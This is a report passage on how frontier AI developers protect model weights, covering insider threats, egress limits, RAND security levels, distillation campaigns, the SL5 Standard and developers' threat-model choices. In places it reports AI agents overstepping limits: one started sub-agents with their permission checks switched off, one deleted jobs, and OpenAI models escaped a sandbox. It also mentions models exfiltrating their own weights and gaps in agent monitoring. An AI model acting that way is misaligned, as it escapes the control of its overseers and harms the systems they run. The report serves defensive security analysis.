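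These incidents are also relevant to weight theft, because a model that can break out of its environment might copy its own weights or help an intruder copy them. Google notes that its security measures also protect against a model that tries to exfiltrate itself.

### Who notices an intruder

Dishonest insiders are harder to detect than outside hackers. A researcher stealing weights may use a genuine account on an approved laptop at their usual desk, so login checks find nothing wrong. An insider-risk team has to look for suspicious behaviour instead, such as someone opening files unrelated to their project. Google DeepMind said in 2023 that Google had a dedicated team for insider threats and abuse within its wider detection group. Background checks, which Google lists at Level 2+, are meant to identify risky people earlier, but they can't show what an employee will decide to do years later.

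Google's detection group works in shifts around the world, so that somebody is always on duty during their normal working day. A theft that starts on Friday evening should not go unnoticed until Monday morning. Anthropic describes a central collection of security logs, automatic alerts for odd activity, and honeypots, which are decoy systems. Employees have no reason to touch these decoys, so anyone who opens one is probably an intruder. Egress limits and two-party authorisation also make detection easier, because they leave fewer ways to reach and move the weights.

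A logging system can't help with activity it doesn't record. In an accident described on ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to check this against.

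The accident involved no theft, but an intruder who quietly copied files would have left a less obvious sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. Its wider monitoring of AI agents was also uneven. According to the August report, one monitor read a quarter of the more consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2 per cent of another category of internal traffic. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents.

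Companies also attack their own systems to find gaps of this kind. Google has had a "red team", a group that plays the attacker, for more than a decade, and by 2023 it had added separate red teams with AI expertise. At Level 2+, the simulated attackers may include advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient groups that often work for states. Anthropic hires outside specialists to break into its systems and pays people who report flaws. Outside auditors also suggested important improvements to its first design for the ASL-3 controls.

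A METR employee also spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for ways around Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. The findings are uncomfortable for Anthropic, but they gave it specific faults to repair, which a certificate of compliance would not have done.

### How fast the weights can leave

An egress limit is designed for the case where an attacker has already reached the weights. It caps how fast data can leave the protected environment, so that copying the weights out takes long enough for someone to notice and stop it.

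The time needed is the size of the file divided by the permitted speed. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the company stores each in two bytes. The file is then 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. At 1 megabyte (a million bytes) a second, it takes 2 million seconds to leave, or about 23 days. The same cap has very different effects on other things worth stealing:

| Stolen item | Size | Time to leave at 1 megabyte a second |
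|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| The same weights at half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 6 days |
| A large mailbox | 10 gigabytes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| A signing key | A few kilobytes | Less than a hundredth of a second |

To make the mailbox take 23 days to steal as well, the company would have to lower the cap to 5 kilobytes a second. An ordinary 5-megabyte attachment would then take almost 17 minutes to send, which no email user would tolerate. No practical cap would protect the signing key, and with a key like the one Storm-0558 used, a thief can read the mail through the service's ordinary interface. Egress limits suit weights because the files are enormous and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to send them anywhere.

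The second row of the table shows one way to weaken the defence. A thief with enough control inside the system could store each weight less precisely before copying it. The model would lose some quality, but the theft would take a quarter of the time. A company that needs a week to detect and stop a theft could allow about 3.3 megabytes a second if it planned for theft of the full file, but only 0.8 if it expected the thief to compress it. That limit must cover all outbound connections combined, because ten connections capped at 1 megabyte a second each would let the full file out in a little over two days.

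A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate traffic. A popular chatbot that produces a million words a second sends out roughly 6 megabytes of plain text a second, several times the cap in the example. The company therefore can't put one tight cap on all its outgoing data. It has to draw a boundary around the computers that hold the weights, let the answers out by a controlled route, and monitor that route for pieces of the weights hidden among the answers.

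In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary". It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not there yet. Setting the limits had already helped Anthropic, because it had to find out how data left its systems. It also saw them as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it might eventually have to do.

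Two newer measures make the limits harder to get around. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so a thief has to find a permitted route and then use it slowly. A separate rule prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Without that rule, a thief might copy the files to another account with the same cloud provider without being slowed by the limits.

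RAND's SL4 calls for hardware that enforces the limit, whereas the February Risk Report describes "network-level restrictions". If those restrictions are software settings, an attacker who gains control of the network could raise the limit. Neither kind of limit would stop someone from physically stealing the disks from a data centre.

### Inherited controls and new ones

Dan Lahav, one of the researchers behind RAND's study, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that some attacks on weights are "information security classics" and others could be unique to weights. The defences divide in much the same way. Zero trust, two-party authorisation, allowlisting, change management, insider-risk teams, constant monitoring and simulated attacks all existed before frontier models, and AI companies have mostly just applied them to weights. Anthropic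 says many of its main ASL-3 measures follow the practice of "other security-conscious organizations".

Anthropic makes an exception for egress limits, which it calls "a more unique, experimental control". RAND had already recommended them in 2024, but they depend on model weights being much larger than emails. Checks for tampering in training data and sandboxes that have to hold a capable model are also newer measures, and developers don't have decades of experience with any of the three.

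Frontier AI developers say little about foreign states, even when they describe the inherited controls. Anthropic came closest to an outright claim in 2023, when it wrote that major technology companies already used two-party control "to defend against the most advanced threat actors". That phrase surely includes state hackers, but Anthropic named no state, company or incident in the post and gave no evidence of how well the control had worked. When it recommended allowlisting two years later, it cited "industry experience" without saying whose or against which attackers.

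Google has a stronger case for linking its defences to state attacks, but it says less about it. Its 2023 answer to the British government presents zero trust as one of Google's achievements, but the security section does not mention Aurora, Gmail or any foreign government, so only readers who know the history will see the connection. The 2026 framework proposes testing defences by simulating advanced persistent threats, which use the methods of state hackers, but it describes the extra measures at that level as protection against insiders and non-state attackers.

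## Where experience with email carries over to AI models and where it does not

Developers rarely explain in full why a defence that protected email should also protect model weights. The argument needs four premises:

1. The attackers are the same. The states that broke into email and cloud services will also try to steal AI models.
2. The attackers use the same methods.
3. The earlier defences worked.
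4. Model weights behave like the data that those defences protected.

A developer who doubts one of these premises may still want the defences used for email, but can't cite their record with email as proof that they are enough for AI models.

### The attackers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on defending themselves against hackers. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will probably not change what hostile groups want, but is highly likely to make their attacks faster, more efficient and larger in scale. Operation Aurora was already a theft of intellectual property, and a state that wanted Google's secrets in 2009 has good reason to want a frontier model now.

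There is less direct evidence that these groups have targeted the models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, says that Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracks, though it may have missed some. Google did see these groups using its Gemini models as a tool. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would win the target's attention. The Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher and had Gemini plan tests of weaknesses at specific American targets.

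AI also gives weaker attackers abilities that used to require a skilled team. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI models, describes one test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the Institute had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network.

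According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. RAND's weakest class of attacker has up to $1,000 to spend. Because RAND's classes tie an attacker's skill to money and staff, they may now underrate what a low-budget operation can do. Thesis9 cautions that the Institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Someone who had stolen the weights could remove the safeguards, but a hobbyist using the public version would have to get past them first.

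The best argument for the old defences is that AI models face the same attackers email did, plus some new ones. States are still the most capable, and a company that can keep out a foreign intelligence agency should also be able to keep out a hobbyist with an AI agent. Experience with email therefore remains relevant.

### The methods

The NCSC's recent findings strongly support ordinary good practice. On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. Security teams originally designed them to test their own defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found nothing new about the weaknesses attackers were exploiting and judged that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The FBI has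 warned that state-backed groups and criminals both use one of these frameworks, Artex.

These attacks make the old lessons more urgent. The NCSC warned that an AI agent can find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Microsoft's neglected signing key and test account were weaknesses of this kind. An agent searches exhaustively and costs little to run, so a company can no longer rely on such weaknesses going unnoticed.

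Still, the NCSC's finding is not conclusive for AI developers, because it covers organisations in many sectors, few of which own anything that a state would spend a year and $10 million to steal. A developer has to worry most about the few attacks that good practice would not prevent. The NCSC could also count only the attacks that somebody noticed. Today's frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the agency warns that future ones may prioritise stealth.

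In December the NCSC sounded more alarmed. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that the progress of frontier models changes "the risk calculus for all organisations". This is consistent with the November statement, which described attacks that had already happened, mostly with cheap models, whereas the Zero Energy test shows what the strongest models can do against a better-defended network.

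Defenders can use AI too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that AI lets companies find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, still expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because defensive systems that act on their own are not yet reliable. Frontier developers are better placed than most because they can use their strongest models for defence before anyone outside has them.

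### The record of the earlier defences

Microsoft had defended email for decades when Chinese and Russian hackers read the mail of its customers and executives. The hackers got in where Microsoft had failed to apply established controls: it had not replaced an old signing key, and a test account did not require a second proof of identity. The breaches are therefore little evidence against individual controls such as security keys, but if Microsoft, with its money and experience, left such gaps, a young and fast-growing AI developer probably has some too.

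A developer with no known theft of weights also has weaker evidence that its defences work than an email provider with no known intrusion, because a theft of weights is easier to miss. Suppose a company has a 30 per cent chance of noticing each visit by a spy, independent of the other visits. A spy who wants someone's mail has to keep coming back for new messages, and the chance that the company notices none of ten visits is less than 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰). A thief who can take the weights in one visit has a 70 per cent chance of going unnoticed. These numbers are invented, and egress limits narrow the gap by forcing the thief to stay longer.

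### Weights compared with email

An email provider that discovers an intruder can still protect future messages. Microsoft, for example, locked Storm-0558 out by revoking a key. If an AI developer discovers an intruder a day after the model weights were stolen, locking the intruder out protects the next model but not the stolen one.

A stolen model may lose its commercial value quickly but remain dangerous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, after two years a rival could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power the original needed, so the developer would have lost only a temporary lead. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so two years later.

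AI models also differ from email in the access that staff need. Engineers can run an email service without reading customers' messages, but AI researchers need programs that read the weights, often for days, to train models, fine-tune them and study their internal workings. If a colleague had to approve every reading, the work would stop. A developer can instead let most researchers send requests to a model through an interface that returns answers but never the weights. This is enough for people who only need to see how the model behaves. Those who study or change its internal workings need closer access, so the developer has to trust more people and programs than it would like.

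The large size of weight files helps the developer, because limits on how much data can leave the network (egress limits) make the files harder to steal. But securing email has given defenders less experience with egress limits than with the other controls.

### Copying a model through its public interface

A rival can also copy much of a model without access to its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Google and its competitors object when others distil their models without permission.

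Google Threat Intelligence Group observed that stealing a company's technical secrets used to require breaking into its network, whereas a customer of an AI service can try to copy the model's abilities through normal access. In its main example, attackers tried to get the full text of the reasoning Gemini produces while working out an answer, which Google usually shows users only in summary. They told Gemini to keep its thinking in the same language as the user's question. Google found more than 100,000 such prompts, covering so many kinds of task that it suspected an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

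Other campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach without any bad intent, so the pattern shows up only when somebody looks at many accounts together.

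In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, which names the same three firms plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, these companies spread their requests over several providers, hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is weaker than direction, but it makes it harder to distinguish a commercial rival from a state.

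Email defences do little to stop customers from distilling a model through its answers. A security key keeps out impostors, but the customer is logging in to their own account. Zero trust lets the request through because the customer is allowed to ask questions. An egress limit around the weights doesn't help either, because the answers are supposed to leave. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who extracted protected reasoning this way, by manipulating their exchanges with the company's models, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence.

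Developers therefore need different defences. They can look for suspicious patterns across accounts, hide their models' full reasoning, and close accounts that break the rules. Google also uses measures that make its models' answers less useful for training a student model. Email providers' long experience with fake accounts is probably better preparation for this than anything they learned about protecting their own networks.

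Distillation is in one respect a smaller loss than the theft of weights, because the rival gets only an imitation, usually a weaker one, and still has to pay for the training. But Anthropic argues that the imitation is unlikely to have the original's safeguards, so some of the danger remains. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, which is a reason to read its account with care. Still, several developers and the US government have now described large distillation campaigns, while nobody has publicly documented a comparable series of weight thefts.

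### The loss of research know-how

A competitor may also want to know how a company trains its models. In a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of these insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak in a chat at a party.

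The researchers consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, most of them inherited from RAND's earlier study of weights. Six are new and mostly involve watching or listening to people:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- learning from former employees
- surveillance from outside the organisation
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

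The experts worried most about human intelligence, the gathering of secrets from people. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. An AI assistant with access to all of a company's code can also reveal a secret project to an employee who isn't authorized to know about it.

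Controls designed for email help with stolen passwords and infected laptops, but a security key can't stop a researcher from revealing what they know. RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research into separate areas so that few people know the whole. The study sets out five cumulative insight security levels (ISLs), which match the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for model weights.

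| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, separate AI tools for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Lone professionals | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for AI research, software that flags unusual behaviour by staff |
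| ISL4 | Routine state operations | Encryption between compartments, strict travel rules, planted false information to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Nobody works in two of the most secret compartments, no remote work, living quarters on site |

At ISL1 and ISL2, most measures are ordinary good practice, and the experience of other industries carries over well. By ISL4, a company controls where its researchers travel and asks them to report relationships. Specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted that some physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the cost. Those with an intelligence background mostly considered them essential against states. Both groups broadly accepted that strict security is expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. RAND leaves that judgement to each company.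 A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

This flexibility has a drawback. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, and compartments are designed to prevent that, so a company that protects its know-how like a spy agency may produce less of it.

### Why companies cannot reach SL5 alone

SL5, RAND's highest security level for model weights, is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* explains why companies would need government help to reach that level. In it, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, argues that no existing facility can both run frontier AI at full capacity and defend it against such an operation. The United States is years away from having that protection.

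Money is part of the problem. Nevo puts the cost of full-scale secure data centres at tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. A company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state secretly alters a model so that it will fail in a war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't.

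Even a very rich and public-spirited company would lack things that only a government has. The US government has not shared some of its technology for detecting hardware tampering. It can change the law on how far employers may investigate their staff. Its intelligence agencies can warn a company about a particular foreign operation and test the company's defences with methods that commercial testers can't reproduce. Experience with email is of limited use here, because Google and Microsoft never had to show that their ordinary offices and data centres could withstand a state's most important operation.

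Nevo wants the government to develop these tools early so the country can use them quickly if it needs to. The proposal would not force every developer to adopt SL5 now.

### What the SL5 Standard adds to ordinary practice

A nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to make that possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft of its standard. Security specialists from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft adds to the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so it keeps most of what organisations already know and concentrates on work that takes years to prepare.

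People may work with protected models only in "Red Zones", rooms modelled on those where US officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless safety rules require them. Staff enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a skilled spy can use to work out what a machine is doing. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

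Machines that handle the weights also need shielded racks that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Inside the racks, the standard calls for AI chips that:

- prove their identity with a key built in at the factory
- run only approved code
- encrypt the data that passes between them
- keep their memory closed to the computer they are plugged into
- resist physical tampering.

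The aim is to protect the weights even after a hacker has taken over the surrounding computer. Current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection still depends on a separate processor, and chipmakers generally don't promise protection against physical attack. A developer has to persuade a chipmaker to include these features years before the chips arrive, because it can't add them later with a software update.

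The requirements for staff go well beyond an ordinary background check. Every job has one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and those at the top two levels also have interviews. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company can't investigate people as a government can, and leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5.

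The network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted disks. The limit might make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres, and the Task Force is asking for ideas on how to avoid that. Programmers can't experiment freely inside an enclave, because all code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there.

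A company could not run a public chatbot from such a network because customers couldn't reach it. The Task Force instead has in mind a developer whose models have nearly automated AI research and are worth more for their work inside the company than for the answers the company sells. Email providers never had this option because a mail server is of little use if nobody outside can reach it.

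## How developers decide which attackers to defend against

Frontier developers match each model's protection to what the model can do, and accept that some attackers could still get in. Building SL5 around every model would mean spending a lot of money to guard systems that could do little harm. Developers weigh who would gain from a stolen copy, whether those people could steal it, how bad the harm would be, and how much the protection would slow down research.

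### From a model's abilities to a security level

The decision starts with tests of the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when the ASL-3 Security Standard took effect, called for tests on copies without safety training, since a thief might have such a copy. Testers also had to allow for improvements someone could make to a stolen model in the following months. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

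A thief can steal a model before its release, so protection has to be ready early. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore lets the company delay safeguards against misuse until just before release, but requires security controls earlier.

Tests show what a thief would get. They don't show how much protection is worth paying for, which depends on the chance of theft, the harm and the cost. Suppose a theft would do harm worth H, and a higher security level would cut the chance of theft from p₁ to p₂ at a cost of C in money and lost research. The higher level is worth having if

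(p₁ − p₂) × H > C

Suppose a theft would cause $10 billion of harm, and a higher security level would cut the chance of theft from 5 to 2 per cent. That level would prevent $300 million of harm on average, so it is worth spending up to that amount on it. But if the developer would bear only $1 billion of the harm and counted only its own losses, it would spend no more than $30 million. Nevo described this problem when he argued that governments should help pay for SL5.

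These numbers are invented, and Google's and Anthropic's policies contain no such calculation. The policies give reasons in words instead, and most of these concern one of the quantities in the formula.

### Google DeepMind's table

In its April 2026 framework, Google recommends a security level for each of five capability thresholds. It describes these levels as the minimum the whole field should apply, and its own security may often be stronger.

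| What the model can do | Level | Reason for protecting it | Reason for not going higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, so a theft or leak could be very damaging | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause severe harm | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want it | Automated defences and changes in society could limit the harm, so the cost to innovation is probably too high |
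| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2+ | It could cause severe harm on a large scale | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI | The speed-up comes from models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone are worth less |
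| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous models, perhaps with no effective defence against them | None, but the whole field must adopt the level |

The most surprising row is the one for cyberattacks, where Google expects states to be interested in such a model but recommends a security level aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google is betting that defenders will adapt before a stolen copy does too much damage. But the NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more than defenders at first. Defenders would also have no reason to hurry if a spy stole the model without anyone noticing.

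Google's argument about manipulation also relies on the harm taking time. If a model has to change people's minds over many conversations, somebody may notice the pattern and warn the public. Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

Google reasonably argues that a thief who copies the weights of a model that speeds up AI research does not automatically get the software, data and working methods that made the model so useful to Google. But this is also a reason to guard those other things more closely, and Google's security levels deal with the weights. A state that can steal the weights may be able to steal the tools too.

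Once a model can fully automate AI research, Google no longer accepts harm to innovation as a reason for weaker security. Google's Level 4 corresponds to RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop a routine operation by a leading state.

All five levels are recommendations, and Google can decide that other protection is adequate, based partly on what other developers do. In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI welcomes the April changes but criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement. Google says little about who makes these decisions or what happens when its teams disagree.

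### Can people who could not steal a model still get it?

Google stops at Level 2+ in the weapons row because it judges that people without access to experts are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of OC3, RAND's class for criminal syndicates and insiders. This reasoning is somewhat persuasive. A model that explains laboratory work to beginners is most useful to people who lack experts, and a small group without experts is unlikely to have a team of professional hackers.

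But the people who steal a model may not be the ones who use it. Suppose a group that wants a biological weapon has a 1 per cent chance of stealing the model directly. A criminal gang has a 10 per cent chance of stealing it and, if it succeeds, a 20 per cent chance of publishing the weights or selling them to the group. The group then has a 2 per cent chance of getting the model through the gang, twice its chance of stealing it directly. These numbers are again invented, but direct theft could easily be the smaller part of the risk.

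Some thieves are more likely than others to share stolen model weights. A gang that wants money could sell copies, or keep the weights and charge people to use a version that never refuses requests. An employee with a grievance might put the weights online. A state that stole a model to get ahead of its rivals has a good reason to keep it secret, because publishing the weights would also give them to those rivals. It could still give a copy to an armed group it supports.

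Cheap AI agents also weaken the claim that people with few resources are unlikely to succeed at theft. One such agent got through the simulated Zero Energy network for about $50. A group that could never have afforded to hire ten hackers may soon be able to rent AI agents with comparable abilities.

Google's choice of Level 2+ is easier to justify than the reason it gives. If only the hacking skill of would-be weapon makers mattered, Level 2 might be enough, and METR records that Google recommended Level 2 for the same threshold in the previous version of its framework. Level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, who are among the thieves most likely to pass a model on. It leaves a gap against states, which are less likely to share a stolen model but much more likely to succeed in stealing one.

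### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic limited its ASL-3 Security Standard on the grounds that the attackers best able to steal the model would gain little from it. This is nearly the opposite of Google's argument that the people who would gain most from the model could not steal it.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic required ASL-3 security for models that could help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction. Such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of harm, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset this.

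The standard covers criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers, but it excludes two kinds of outsider:

- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with a new combination of attacks or by recruiting an employee
- about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can devise new attacks using flaws the software's maker doesn't know about.

Anthropic reasoned that further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists doesn't need a model that helps undergraduates. Anthropic set a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources, and expected such models to need ASL-4, a standard it had not yet written.

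This explains why a state might not want the model for weapons, but a state could still steal it for other reasons, such as espionage or commercial advantage, and then lose control of its copy. Anthropic's argument therefore has the same weakness as Google's, because both companies consider what the thief would do with the model but pay too little attention to who might get it next.

### The May 2025 change

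On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard's protection against its own staff. The standard had previously made an explicit exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The revision excluded any insider who was "sophisticated" or compromised by a state.

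The word "sophisticated" is misleading here. In a footnote, Anthropic defined it to include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with no espionage skills therefore counts as sophisticated if they can request a few hours of access to such a system. The standard still covers only employees who cannot request access and would have to break in or trick a colleague. RAND's OC3 includes an insider with real access, so on this point ASL-3 requires less than RAND's SL3.

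Anthropic relaxed one of its security requirements just before it had to comply, which is open to objection because a safety policy is supposed to fix the requirements before a company knows how hard they will be to meet. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to relax it. Under its own rules, if it could not meet the standard or find an equivalent temporary measure, it would have had to restrict the model's release and hold back the training of stronger ones. This doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, but outsiders can't rule it out, and the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final judgement on whether it had complied.

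According to the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses arises when large numbers of people can use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft of the model's weights. It adds that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so these employees do not significantly affect the risk.

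An employee publishing a model's weights can be a greater danger than a jailbreak, even if it is less likely, because the effects can last much longer. Anthropic can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, but it can't recall published weights.

The small number of employees who could steal the weights is not very reassuring without figures. If 20 people could steal them and each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a theft that year would be about 2 per cent. With 200 people, it would be about 18 per cent. Anthropic's policy does not give the number, and nobody knows how likely any one employee is to steal the weights.

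Anthropic also requires ASL-3 security for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but it gave a separate reason. It said the main danger from these models is that they sabotage the company's own work, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights. Google takes theft more seriously for models that speed up AI research, although its threshold is a larger effect on research than Anthropic's.

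The change may have made little difference to daily security. Anthropic still requires a second person to approve access to the weights, which makes theft harder for the employees whom the standard excludes. But the revision did reduce the protection that Anthropic had to demonstrate before releasing a model.

### Anthropic's current thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It still uses the name ASL-3 for its existing protections, but it no longer defines future levels by lists of controls. Instead it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about particular attackers. The July version of the policy from Anthropic applies this to weapons and automated research:

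| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Probably security close to RAND's SL4 |
| Automate research in AI or other fields important to international security | Ambitious security research, and AI analysis of logs from all critical AI development | Probably security close to SL4, plus strict limits on insiders |

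The gap is widest in the middle row. Anthropic believes a model able to replace world-leading weapons experts should probably be protected against routine state operations, but it promises only protection as strong as a standard that excludes states that target the company. It says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

For fully automated research, Anthropic and Google recommend about the same level of security. Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach in one respect, because it counts a model as able to replace the company's researchers even if the model costs up to five times as much as they do. At that threshold, Anthropic again considers the insiders it excluded in 2025, and recommends that even the chief executive and the engineers with the most access be unable to use the models for catastrophic harm.

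Anthropic would also set its security level according to the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, and members of the regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This makes sense if the main worry is that a thief would remove the safeguards, because a state that accepts the same rules would have less reason to do so. But members would need a reliable way to check on one another, since states also steal from their partners.

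### What security costs in research speed

Google mentions "costs to innovation" several times but puts no figure on them. Some are easy to see, since security teams need staff and a researcher who has to wait for approval runs fewer experiments in a day.

OpenAI provided a better picture in the summer of 2026, after its models had escaped from a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI:

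- stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release
- put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold
- kept a significant number of other jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems
- spent computing power on monitoring equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models used to produce their output.

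The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These measures were mainly meant to contain the models and gather evidence that they behaved as intended, so the figures don't measure what it takes to prevent theft. But some of the same work, such as isolating networks and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access, also makes theft harder.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that how much security slows research depends on when a developer adopts it. Much of the delay came from rebuilding systems already in use, which a company has to do only once and could do before it has a dangerous model, but monitoring continues for as long as the models run. A developer that cites research speed as a reason for weaker security should therefore separate lasting delays from those that better planning would have avoided.

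Research speed is a legitimate consideration, because security can also delay safety research and useful products. But when a company decides that stronger protection is not worth the drawbacks, it is partly deciding how much risk other people should bear.

### How other developers name their attackers

Other developers explain their choices in less detail. The table's entries for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI come from the policies that METR compared in December 2025.

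| Developer | Outside attackers | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No particular class | Screening, training and monitoring of staff |
| Microsoft | "Most cybercrime groups", for high-risk models | Included |
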